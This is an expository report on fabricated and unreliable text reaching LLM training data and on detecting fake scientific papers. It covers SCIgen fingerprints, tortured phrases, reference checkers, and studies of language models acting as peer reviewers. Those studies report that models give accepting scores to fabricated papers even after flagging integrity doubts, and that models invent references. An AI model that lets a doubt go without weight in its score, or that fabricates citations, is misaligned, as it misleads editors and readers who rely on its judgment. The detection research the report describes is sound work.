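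The other measurement separates style from content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores went up in all 26 subject areas. The rewriting had a stronger effect on the scores of two other classifiers. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of documents moved from rejection to acceptance. That share is modest, but only the style of the documents had changed. Fabricators work hard on style, and paraphrasing software or a chatbot can supply it with little effort. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a corpus written entirely by machine got the highest FineWeb-Edu score of the six it compared.

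Part of the problem is the model that supplied the original ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 pages by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages where rewriting made a large difference, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Olmo 3's classifier uses different examples of good text, including chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, so it may score a helpful forum post highly. It ranks web pages within each of 24 topics, and the ranking affects how often they appear in the training data. In the example the developers give, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. A hoax that reads like a good explanation could therefore appear more often in training than a badly written correction, even if the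 same number of websites had copied each.

Some developers now attach several labels to each document instead of a single score. Idahl and colleagues' models apply 18 labels and have labelled documents more than three billion times. The "content integrity" label measures whether the text is complete and readable, not whether it is true. Fiction falls under "creative", and deadpan satire could easily fall under "news report", which requires only a neutral, descriptive tone. The label closest to a check on truth is "technical correctness" in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a 24-trillion-token dataset from the company Essential AI. A model with half a billion parameters assigned this label from the text alone, so it might detect a mistake in an equation but could hardly detect that an eye disease was made up.

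FineWeb, FineWeb2 and Dolma 3 have no documented step that screens for satire, hoaxes or retracted papers. Comeau's article and the preprint could still be filtered out for other reasons, such as a low quality score.

### When a model rewrites the text

Olmo 3's second stage of training, on 100 billion selected tokens, also included text that other models had rewritten. About 6% of the tokens came from Reddit posts and comments in academically relevant forums, which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had turned into multiple-choice questions. Another 5% was questions and answers that a model had written from web pages. In a trial run, adding the Reddit questions raised the score on a broad test of knowledge by three points.

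Rewriting is risky for satire because it removes tone and absurdity, the cues that survive all the earlier steps. If a model turned Comeau's article into a quiz, the quiz might include the question "How far ahead of mainland Nova Scotia is Cape Breton's time?" with "12 minutes" as the correct answer, and nothing in the question would look like a joke. A careful model might refuse to write it, but the developers don't report testing for this.

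### Retracted papers in a real dataset

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked whether 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 appear in peS2o, a collection of academic papers that developers have used for training. Gracia estimates that about 12,200 do, which is nearly one in three overall and almost half in health and biology. For 79% of a sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

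Most of these papers are not fabricated science. According to the retraction notices, 7% involved falsified or fabricated data, and 22% came from paper mills, which sell sham papers, or had manipulated peer review. Honest error and unreliable results accounted for more than either. Gracia relied on an AI model for nearly all the checking. In his first check of the matching rule, 25 of 30 matches were correct, which fell short of the standard he had set. A larger check of the same rule found 145 of 150 correct, so the overall figure is probably about right. That figure doesn't apply to Olmo 3, whose developers replaced peS2o with their own collection of PDFs.

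The retractions don't seem to reach models by other routes either. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified the articles as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. They produced only 28 false alarms on 34,070 sound articles. A model that classified every article as not retracted would produce similar results.

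Developers could close this gap fairly easily. Crossref, which registers academic publications, distributes machine-readable retraction data that a developer could use to drop or label the affected papers. Satire has no comparable register. Labels might not help in training, however, because a model may learn a claim despite a warning beside it.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Some nonsense reaches the training data without anyone writing it. In November 2022 a Russian chemist who checks papers under a pseudonym pointed out the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a study of wastewater. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, but vegetative electron microscopy doesn't exist. Alexander Magazinov, one of the researchers behind *Tortured phrases*, searched for the term and found it in several other papers, most with authors in Iran. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase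 of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports his suggestion that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" stood at the end of a line in the left column, directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the term to the column error in scans of two papers from the 1950s. They found no other uses until 2017 and 2019, when the term appeared in English captions and abstracts by Iranian researchers. That was probably a separate accident, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers.

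The researchers tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently supplied the phrase. The older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't, while the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable continuations all contained the phrase.

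Snoswell and colleagues concluded that the term most likely came from Common Crawl. This fits the training data, since GPT-3's included a large part of Common Crawl, whereas GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to and BERT on Wikipedia and novels. But GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and larger models remember more rare phrases, so the comparison can't show whether the training data or the model's size made the difference. Completing a passage with the term is also weaker evidence than using it unprompted. The test shows that the models had learned the phrase, but not how many of the later papers got it from a chatbot. The earliest papers came out before GPT-3, so they can't have got it that way.

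None of the filters described above would catch the phrase. Its three words are spelled correctly and appear in grammatical sentences, often in real journals. People missed it too. Elsevier, which published one of the papers, first defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction. Deleting every document that contains the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

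### The case for keeping untrue text

Developers could go much further and train only on text that claims to be factual, which would exclude novels as well as satire. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) tested what a model would lose. They trained two copies of BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the words on either side, on 2 billion words each. One copy was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of self-published novels.

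On Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen, the model trained on Wikipedia guessed 65% of hidden words correctly and the model trained on novels guessed 63%. On those same articles, the novel model did better on about two dozen words, including "you", "she", "could", "know" and "want". It had become better at keeping track of people and at handling what they might think or do. On unseen novels, it guessed 66% correctly, compared with 54% for the Wikipedia model. When the models generated sentences, the Wikipedia model wrote about elections and chart positions, while about half of the novel model's sentences included dialogue.

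This is a real argument for including fiction, because chatbots are used for conversation. The argument is limited because BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, and a modern model could learn pronouns from forums and transcripts. The loss on factual text looks small, though, and some of the two-point drop on Wikipedia must come from training on a quarter less Wikipedia text rather than from confusion caused by the novels.

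Filters also remove more than their designers intend. FineWeb-Edu's selection for textbook prose raised perplexity on tweets in African American English from 247 to 575. A filter for satire would probably also remove some sincere humour and angry opinion. A model trained without any parodies would have little chance of recognising one that a user pasted in or a search engine returned.

These arguments give little reason to keep fabricated science in training data. Novels and parodies contain language that an encyclopedia doesn't, but a sham paper is written to resemble real papers, and a model can learn from millions of those instead.

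## How are computer-generated nonsense papers detected?

Developers who wanted to keep fabricated science out of their training data could most easily find the papers generated by simple programs, because each program reuses its own phrases. Researchers have worked on detecting such papers since at least 2010, mainly to get publishers to withdraw them.

### How SCIgen builds a paper

Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a program that generates computer-science papers with graphs, figures and citations, in 2005. SciELO, a Latin American network of open-access journals, quotes the students' aim to "maximise amusement, rather than coherence". A conference accepted one of the program's papers the same year.

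SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing placeholders with words, with other placeholders, or with a mixture. "Context-free" means that a rule works the same way wherever its placeholder occurs, whatever the rest of the text is about. This toy grammar has four rules and imitates one of SCIgen's opening sentences:

- SENTENCE → Many PEOPLE would agree that, had it not been for THING, the ACT might never have occurred.
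- PEOPLE → physicists | analysts
- THING → wearable compilers | stochastic robots | lossless checksums
- ACT → study of THING | synthesis of THING

The vertical bars separate options, and the program picks among them at random. Suppose it picks "physicists", then "wearable compilers", then "study of THING". The last choice contains a new placeholder, THING, which the program replaces with, say, "stochastic robots". The finished sentence reads: "Many physicists would agree that, had it not been for wearable compilers, the study of stochastic robots might never have occurred."

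These four rules yield 36 different sentences, all grammatical but nonsensical. SCIgen's grammar is far larger and attaches a probability to each option, but it generates the whole paper, from title to bibliography, in the same way. Other programmers adapted the idea to physics and, with Mathgen, to mathematics.

*Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature* (Labbé, Labbé and Portet) compares such grammars with Markov chains, an older kind of generator that chooses each word based on the one or two before it. In Tony Blair's speeches as British prime minister, "majority of" occurs 246 times and is followed by "people" 69 times, so a chain built from those speeches would continue with "people" 28% of the time. A chain the researchers built from Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses produced gibberish that was often ungrammatical. SCIgen's sentences are well formed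 because people wrote most of each one in advance. The prewritten parts help the papers get past careless reviewers but also make the papers easy to trace.

### Comparing vocabulary and structure

The first large search for published SCIgen papers relied on the distance between texts. For two texts of N words each, the distance is

δ(A, B) = Σ |a − b| / 2N,

where a and b are the numbers of times a given word occurs in each text, and the sum runs over every word in either. It is 0 if the texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. At a distance of 0.4, they share 60% of their words, regardless of order.

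Genre has the largest effect on this distance, followed by author, subject and period. Two computer-science papers that are unusually close therefore probably share an author or a topic. SCIgen's papers resemble one another as if a single author with a small vocabulary had written them. When software groups the closest texts first and then merges the groups step by step, a generated paper ends up with other generated ones. Cyril and Dominique Labbé found 85 published SCIgen papers this way in *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature* (2013). Both paid bibliographic services and free ones like Google Scholar had indexed such fakes.

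In passages of 10,000 words, Labbé and colleagues counted an average of 1,539 different words in SCIgen's papers and 1,254 in Mathgen's, compared with 2,178 in real computer-science papers. SCIgen's sentences averaged 13.7 words, compared with 17.3 in the real papers. Most of SCIgen's sentences were close to their average length, whereas human authors mix many short sentences with a few very long ones.

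In 2014, publishers including Springer and the engineering society IEEE withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers. Springer had learned in February that it had published 18 of them. According to *SciDetect discovers fake scientific papers* (2015), it then funded a doctoral student in Cyril Labbé's team to improve detection. The resulting program, SciDetect, checks manuscripts before production begins.

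A different approach tests whether a paper stays on its subject. *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy, 2010) describes a classifier that calculates three scores for each paper: how often keywords from the title and abstract recur in the body, how much the ten most common keywords dominate the text, and how often words from the reference list appear elsewhere. SCIgen papers tend to score badly on such measures because the program picks its jargon at random. The classifier uses the three scores as coordinates and gives each paper the majority label of its three nearest neighbours.

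Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy tested their method on 100 SCIgen papers and 100 real ones. It detected every fake but wrongly flagged two real papers. One was by Peter Scholze, a mathematician who later won the Fields Medal. His abstract was exceptionally short, which left few keywords to look for, and software had garbled his many formulas when converting the PDF to text. Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy conceded that a programmer could beat the test fairly easily by making a generator favour words it had already used.

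Amancio (2015), in *Comparing the topological properties of real and artificially generated scientific manuscripts*, compared papers by how their words connect, regardless of meaning. He removed common words such as "the" and "of", reduced the others to their dictionary forms, and turned each paper into a network in which every distinct word was a point, with a line to each word that occurred next to it. His measures of the network's shape included how often two neighbours of the same word were also neighbours of each other, and how many of the shortest routes through the network passed through a given word. A word that occurs in many different contexts lies on many such routes.

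These measurements separated real papers from SCIgen's with at least 89% accuracy. Amancio acknowledged that this was no better than methods based on the words themselves, and he presented the approach as a complement to them. Its advantage is that changing SCIgen's buzzwords would probably not be enough to evade detection, since the sentence structures would stay the same.

### Searching for the grammar's own sentences

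Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, used a simpler method that covers far more papers. SCIgen's grammar is public, so they picked out phrases from its rules that people would hardly ever write, which they call fingerprints. They then searched for these phrases in Dimensions, which indexes the full text of academic papers. Where the grammar inserts random words in the middle of a sentence, they searched for the fixed parts on either side.

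The current list, Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*, has 257 fingerprints for SCIgen. "Operator error alone cannot account for these results" retrieves 85 papers, and "Motorola bag telephone" retrieves 40. The list also includes the two fixed parts of the toy sentence about physicists, which retrieve 53.

The 2021 search found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. Of the papers it flagged, 83.6% really came from SCIgen. Cabanac and Labbé estimated that SCIgen had produced 75 of every million papers in computing. Cabanac and colleagues estimate that such generated papers make up 4.29 per million in the literature as a whole. Both figures are probably too low, because the search would have missed any paper whose fixed sentences had been rewritten before submission.

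Publishers had formally retracted only 12 of the 243 papers and silently removed another 34. They were still distributing the other 197 without a warning, and charging for some of them. Some of the papers cited real publications, which suggests people were using them to inflate citation counts. SCIgen papers had earlier made an invented researcher, Ike Antkare, one of the most highly cited scientists in the world.

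Mathgen is harder to fingerprint because mathematicians also write in stock phrases. The list has 5,737 Mathgen fingerprints, and most combine phrases that are unremarkable individually. One fingerprint retrieves 11 papers that contain "This is trivial", "This is straightforward" and "This is simple". Some of these could easily be genuine papers that happen to use all three phrases.

### Why rare fakes produce so many false alarms

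Suppose a detector catches every generated paper and wrongly flags only one sound paper in a thousand. That seems excellent. But at 4.29 fakes per million, a search of a million papers would yield about four true finds and about 1,000 false alarms. An editor who opened a flagged paper would have roughly a 0.4% chance of finding a fake. In general, the share of flags that are right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f),

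where p is the prevalence of fakes, r is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, f determines almost everything.

The next table applies this to the literature as a whole and assumes that each method catches every fake.

| Method | True finds per million papers | False alarms per million papers | Share of flags that are right |
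|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword scores (Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy) | 4 | 20,000 | 0.02% |
| Imaginary detector with one error in 1,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Fingerprint search | 4 | 0.8 | 84% |

The first row is rough because its error rate comes from two mistakes in 100 papers. The error rate in the last row is derived from the published precision and prevalence. It is unusually low: the fingerprint search wrongly flags fewer than one sound paper in a million, which no classifier tested on a few hundred papers could demonstrate. Restricting a search to a field where fakes are more common also makes a larger share of its flags correct. In computing, where 75 papers per million are fake, about 7% of the imaginary detector's flags would be right.

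Even the fingerprint search is wrong about one time in six, so a person has to read the paper before anyone accuses its authors. A developer filtering training data can be much less careful, because discarding 1,000 sound papers in a million removes only a tenth of a percent of the data and harms nobody's reputation. The benefit would also be small, though, since four nonsense papers in a million are unlikely to affect a model much, and papers with tortured phrases are a larger problem.

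### How paraphrasing software makes tortured phrases

Plagiarism checkers look for passages that match existing text, so a plagiarist has to change the words. Programs called spinners do this automatically. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, explain that the first generation of spinners simply replaced words with synonyms. This can make everyday language sound odd, but it mostly preserves the meaning. For example, "The cat is eating its food" might become "The feline is savoring its meal".

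Technical terms lose their meaning when their words are replaced with synonyms, because the meaning belongs to the whole expression. Cabanac and colleagues found "irregular timberland" for "random forest", a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They also found "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise", "haze figuring" for "cloud computing" and "credulous Bayes" for "naive Bayes", a statistical method.

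Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, argues that weak English is an unlikely explanation for these phrases, because researchers who aren't native speakers may write clumsy sentences but generally know the terms of their own field from the papers they cite. There is also direct evidence that spinners are responsible. Martel and colleagues took a collection of about 200,000 paragraphs, available both in the original and as rewritten by spinners, and searched it for phrases already known from published papers. They found around 2,000 sentences containing them.

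Spinners are also repetitive. Martel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 94% of the vocabulary in these tools does not regularly change. The same term therefore tends to turn into the same few phrases in paper after paper, so a phrase noticed in one paper can help identify other spun papers.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to notice each tortured phrase first. Martel and colleagues tried to automate this step with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. They hid each word in turn and measured the probability the model assigned to it based on the surrounding words. If a word in a noun phrase was improbable enough, they flagged the whole phrase. Their method caught 87% of the tortured phrases, but only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured. It wrongly flagged "brain tumor" and missed "convoluted neural system", a mangled "convolutional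 neural network". The method is accurate enough to suggest candidates to an expert, but far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone.

### The Problematic Paper Screener

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, runs the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website. Every night it searches the publications in Dimensions (about 120 million, according to CNRS News' *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science*) for known tortured phrases. Its other detectors look for SCIgen and Mathgen papers and for problems such as references to retracted work.

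Cabanac's team and volunteers then read the flagged papers, decide whether each is problematic or genuine, and report the problematic ones on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. They often find new tortured phrases, and the administrators add those that seem unlikely to cause false alarms to the list, so the next search finds more papers. The list grew from 30 phrases in May 2021 to 6,545 fingerprints by mid-2026.

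*Decontamination of the scientific literature* (Cabanac, 2022) reports a total of 2,225 flagged papers in October 2021, 1,823 of them for tortured phrases. Sixty people had by then commented on 602 of them. The count of papers with tortured phrases reached 11,945 in October 2023. The latest dated total, from early 2025, is in Cabanac's *Problematic Paper Screener*, which reports nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases each and more than 280 from SCIgen. The list of phrases grew enormously over the same period, and each new phrase also uncovers papers that have been in print for years, so the increase does not represent a tenfold rise in fraud.

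The threshold of five phrases matters because many fingerprints are weak evidence on their own. *Corvus corone* is on the list because it seems to be a mangled reference to the "crow search algorithm", an optimisation technique. It is also the scientific name of the carrion crow, so searching for it retrieves ornithology papers. "Enormous information" may be a tortured version of "big data" or just a description of a lot of information. Dimensions also ignores punctuation, so it can falsely match a phrase across the end of one sentence and the start of the next.

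The site's main list, Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, therefore shows only papers with at least five tortured phrases or a single unmistakable one, such as "sign to clamor". These are 3% of the papers with any match. If the list is still about as long as it was in early 2025, more than 600,000 papers contain at least one tortured phrase, and most of them are probably genuine.

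A paper about tortured phrases can easily pass the threshold, because a search engine matches strings of words whether an author is using them or quoting them. Besançon quotes so many in his essay that he expected the screener to flag it and a human checker to clear it. Searches for phrases that chatbots leave behind have the same problem. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Latest Crisis* (2024) reports a search for "as of my last knowledge update" that matched six articles, four of which were about ChatGPT. As with "vegetative electron microscopy", a training-data filter based on the phrases alone would discard these articles too.

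Tortured phrases have proved useful for finding suspect papers. In *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal where they were most common, Cabanac and colleagues found that the average time from submission to acceptance had dropped from 202 days in 2018–2020 to 42 days in early 2021, which suggests that peer review had become cursory or worse. Cabanac says the screener contributed to more than 1,000 retractions, and several large publishers now use its fingerprints. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 papers from three conference proceedings in October 2026. One paper described "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably smart grids and smart homes.

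Many other papers remain in print. Besançon counted 6,583 IEEE papers with tortured phrases in 2025, and most of the few hundred he had reported on PubPeer were still available.

The screener also misses papers in fields where nobody has collected tortured phrases. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) examined 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs, and found tortured phrases in two. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The researchers then used the screener to check the 7,375 papers from which they had drawn the sample, and it identified only nine more. At the lowest rate in that range, about 15 papers in total would contain tortured phrases, so the screener may have missed only a few, but at a rate near the middle it would have missed most of them.

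### Why fluent text escapes

Fingerprints are precise because each comes from a particular program's rules or dictionary, and few people would write the same words by chance. But they can't find fakes from any other source. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) points out that Cabanac and Labbé's method detects only papers generated from grammars. A person who makes up an experiment and describes it in normal prose leaves no fingerprint. The bixonimania preprints were full of jokes, but they used standard medical terms, so a search for tortured phrases would probably have missed them.

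Papers written by language models also lack the other cues. They aren't built from a fixed set of sentences, and they stay on one subject, so keyword scores like those of Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy would probably not single them out. When a plagiarist uses a language model to reword a paragraph, "artificial intelligence" usually stays unchanged, because it is by far the most probable phrase in that context.

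Spinners remained in use after ChatGPT arrived in November 2022. By October 2023, the screener had flagged 1,278 papers published that year, according to Martel and colleagues, although some authors had presumably submitted theirs before ChatGPT existed. If fewer new papers eventually contain tortured phrases, the cause could be less plagiarism or plagiarists switching to better software.

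## Can fluent fake papers be caught?

Fluent fakes contain no stock sentences or tortured phrases, so a checker has to examine their data, methods and references. Software can check fairly easily whether the references exist. Judging the data and methods takes knowledge of the subject, and even an expert may be unable to tell from a well-written paper whether anyone ran the experiment.

### Machine-written, unsound or never done

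Discussions of fake papers often treat as one question whether a machine wrote the paper, whether the paper is unsound, and whether anyone did the research. If a chemist has a chatbot write up a careful experiment, the paper is machine-written but the research is real. A mathematician whose proof contains a sign error did the work but got it wrong. A fraudster can write a paper without a chatbot, describe an excellent method and make up the measurements, and the made-up result may even be true.

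Programs can now do some research as well as write about it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes one that starts from an existing paper, extends the work and writes up the results. Conference rules therefore tend to treat authorship and fabrication separately. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if the authors relied heavily on a language model and didn't disclose it. It forbids fabricated data whether or not a model was involved.

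Datasets for testing detectors don't always separate whether a paper is fabricated from whether AI wrote it. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) presents a dataset for detecting made-up tables of results, with 1,215 papers by people and 1,173 by AI. The AI papers are the fabricated ones, so a detector could do well just by recognising machine writing. It would then wrongly flag a paper that used AI to write up real results.

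### Reviewing models that accept their own doubts

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested in *BadScientist* whether language models acting as peer reviewers would notice when a paper reported research that nobody had done. They had GPT-5 write papers about AI with made-up results, using six sets of instructions. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed and scored each paper. The reviewers saw only the paper and could not run code.

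To decide which scores counted as acceptance, the researchers had the same three models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A cutoff of 7 for the average score roughly matched the conference's 32% acceptance rate. Papers scoring above 6.67 had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

Depending on the instructions, between 32% and 67% of the fakes reached the stricter threshold, and between 49% and 82% reached the looser one. Even the least successful set of fakes did about as well as real submissions.

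For 31% to 52% of the fakes, at least one of the three reviewer models raised a concern about the paper's integrity, but the concern often had little effect on the score. o3, which raised concerns most often, still gave accepting scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it had flagged. The figure for o4-mini was at least 50%, and 100% for three of the six sets, but o4-mini raised so few concerns that these percentages are probably based on a handful of papers.

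One possible reason is that an overall score also reflects a paper's clarity and importance, which can outweigh a doubt about its data. Jiang and colleagues recommend that conferences accept a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

Generous scoring may also be part of the explanation. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models' ratings of 898 conference papers with those of human reviewers and found that most of the models were more generous. Llama-3.3-70B rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 rated them about half a point lower at two of the three conferences. Li and colleagues also found that models tend to overrate weak papers in particular. *BadScientist* set its thresholds using the same models' scores for real papers, which corrects for general generosity but not for this tendency.

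Asking the models directly about fabrication helped only a little. Jiang and colleagues mixed 50 fakes with 50 real submissions and asked the models whether each paper contained fabricated or unsupported material. The models answered either as part of a full review or as their only task.

| Reviewing model | Task | Fakes caught | Real papers wrongly flagged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
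| o3 | With a review | 82% | 45% | 67% |
| o3 | Detection only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini | With a review | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini | Detection only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | With a review | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Detection only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. When o3 had no other task, it flagged nearly everything, including most of the real papers. Adding the question to the normal review led to more integrity warnings, but it also raised the share of papers with accepting scores from 28% to 44%.

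No human reviewers took part, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better. These models date from the first half of 2025, and a stronger model might notice more implausible numbers. But if a fabricator keeps the numbers plausible and consistent, the text contains no sign of fabrication. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* gives the example of made-up ablation studies, which are experiments that remove parts of a system one at a time to learn what each contributes. Even if every ablation study in a paper were made up, a reviewer with only the manuscript could not find out. The report recommends giving reviewing programs the code and result files too. That would make fabrication more work, though a fabricator could also make up the files.

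### Asking for errors instead of a review

Asking a model whether a paper is unsound is more promising, because an error is often visible in the text. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, suggest that models look only for serious errors and that people judge novelty and importance. They tested this on 245 papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, whose authors had withdrawn them from the preprint server arXiv and explained what was wrong. Each model could report up to five problems per paper and had no web access. It scored a hit only if two judging models, o3 and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that one of the problems matched the authors' explanation. Both judges were also among the models tested, so o3 helped to judge its own answers.

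The best model, o3, found the error in 48% of the papers when it had the PDF and in 51% when it had the source files, at a cost of six to eight cents per paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found only 11% from PDFs, because it reported no problem in most papers. False alarms were the main weakness. The judging models estimated that only 23% to 36% of the reported problems were real, depending on which model reported them, but no human expert checked these estimates. If they are right, an editor using o3 would have to read about three reported problems to find a real one.

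Ordinary published papers may produce even more false alarms. Thelwall asked three open models whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors" in their research methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure of. Gemma 3 reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles in every journal, so its reports do little to separate flawed papers from sound ones. For GPT OSS the figure ranged from 58% to 95%. Thelwall checked the models' claims about 30 articles by hand and found plausible ones for only two. For the other 28, the claims were wrong or were about trivial matters such as a missing decimal point.

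More recent models do better, at least on errors that researchers plant. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into copies of 30 new papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos to reversed conclusions. When asked in one sentence for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. A long set of checking instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37%. The instructions barely helped GPT-5.5 in astrophysics but raised its rate in machine learning from 64% to 81%.

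On unaltered copies of the papers, fewer than 10% of flags from most systems were clearly false. This isn't directly comparable with Zhang and Abernethy's seemingly far worse result, because the two studies count differently. Zhang and Abernethy counted a reported problem as real only if both judges confirmed it. Zubeldia and colleagues set aside vague or tentative points and counted a flag as false only if their checks clearly contradicted it. Even by this more lenient standard, flags about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

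The hardest errors to catch in the astrophysics papers were misreported citations, where the cited paper exists but says something else. Even with the long instructions, GPT-5.5 caught only 18% of them. The researchers' own program, Skepthical, caught 47%, because it has to download and read the cited papers. The coding agent Claude Code was also allowed to download papers but never did. On the machine learning papers, the best models did at least as well as Skepthical without reading the sources, probably because the literature was already in their training data.

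Every planted error contradicts another part of the paper, the rules of arithmetic or a cited source. A made-up experiment doesn't have to contradict any of these, so a high score on this test doesn't mean a model can detect fabricated research.

### Checking that references exist

References are the easiest part of a paper to check automatically. A cited reference "exists or it does not", as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) put it in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. A program can test which by searching for the title in databases that list most academic publications, without needing to understand the subject. Experiments are harder to check because no comparable database lists every experiment that people have run.

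The AI-detection company GPTZero checked 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, had accepted in 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported at least 100 invented references, each confirmed by a person at the company. The references appeared in at least 53 papers, each read by three to five reviewers.

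Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault. Sixty-six were entirely made up, including one by "John Smith and Jane Doe". Another 27 mixed true and false details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Four had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper, which would reassure a reviewer who clicked the link and looked no further. Two still contained placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one attributed a plausible but nonexistent title to an author who may be real. Ansari did the sorting alone, so another reader might have classified some references differently.

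One of the invented references had already appeared in the first version of a 2024 preprint. Ansari suggests that a language model learned it in training and repeated it. A chatbot could instead have found the preprint through web search, or an author could have copied the reference by hand.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in four large repositories contained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and compared the share they couldn't find with the share from before ChatGPT, to allow for real works that the databases have always missed. By August 2025, invented references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science and law. About 79% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When papers moved from the biology preprint server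 bioRxiv to a journal, 85% of the references that the search couldn't match were still there.

These estimates are for whole collections, and deciding whether a particular reference is fake is much harder. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on real references and faulty ones, some of which were real works with wrong details. The last column of this table applies the checkers' error rates to a collection in which 2% of references are fake, a level Kim et al. consider realistic.

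| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, no search | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Access to databases didn't make GPT-5.1's flags more reliable, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, and each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or its details conflict with the record. The combination in the last row works much better, but the researchers developed the rule-based program alongside the test, so its score probably overstates how well it works. If 0.39% of references are fake, as Zhao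 and colleagues estimate for arXiv, only about one flag in ten would be right even with those error rates.

Models without search have particular trouble recognizing new papers as real. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of real references from 2024 and 2025 as fake, presumably because those papers were not in its training data.

Existing tools have similar problems. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged fewer sound references (20) but found only 18 of the problematic ones. Some errors occurred because the software misread a reference in the PDF before searching for it.

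Conferences have started to use such checks anyway. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, arranged for GPTZero to check every reference in every submitted paper. Senior organisers verify the flagged references before they reject a paper. This step is necessary because a single unverifiable reference can lead to rejection and a ban on further submissions.

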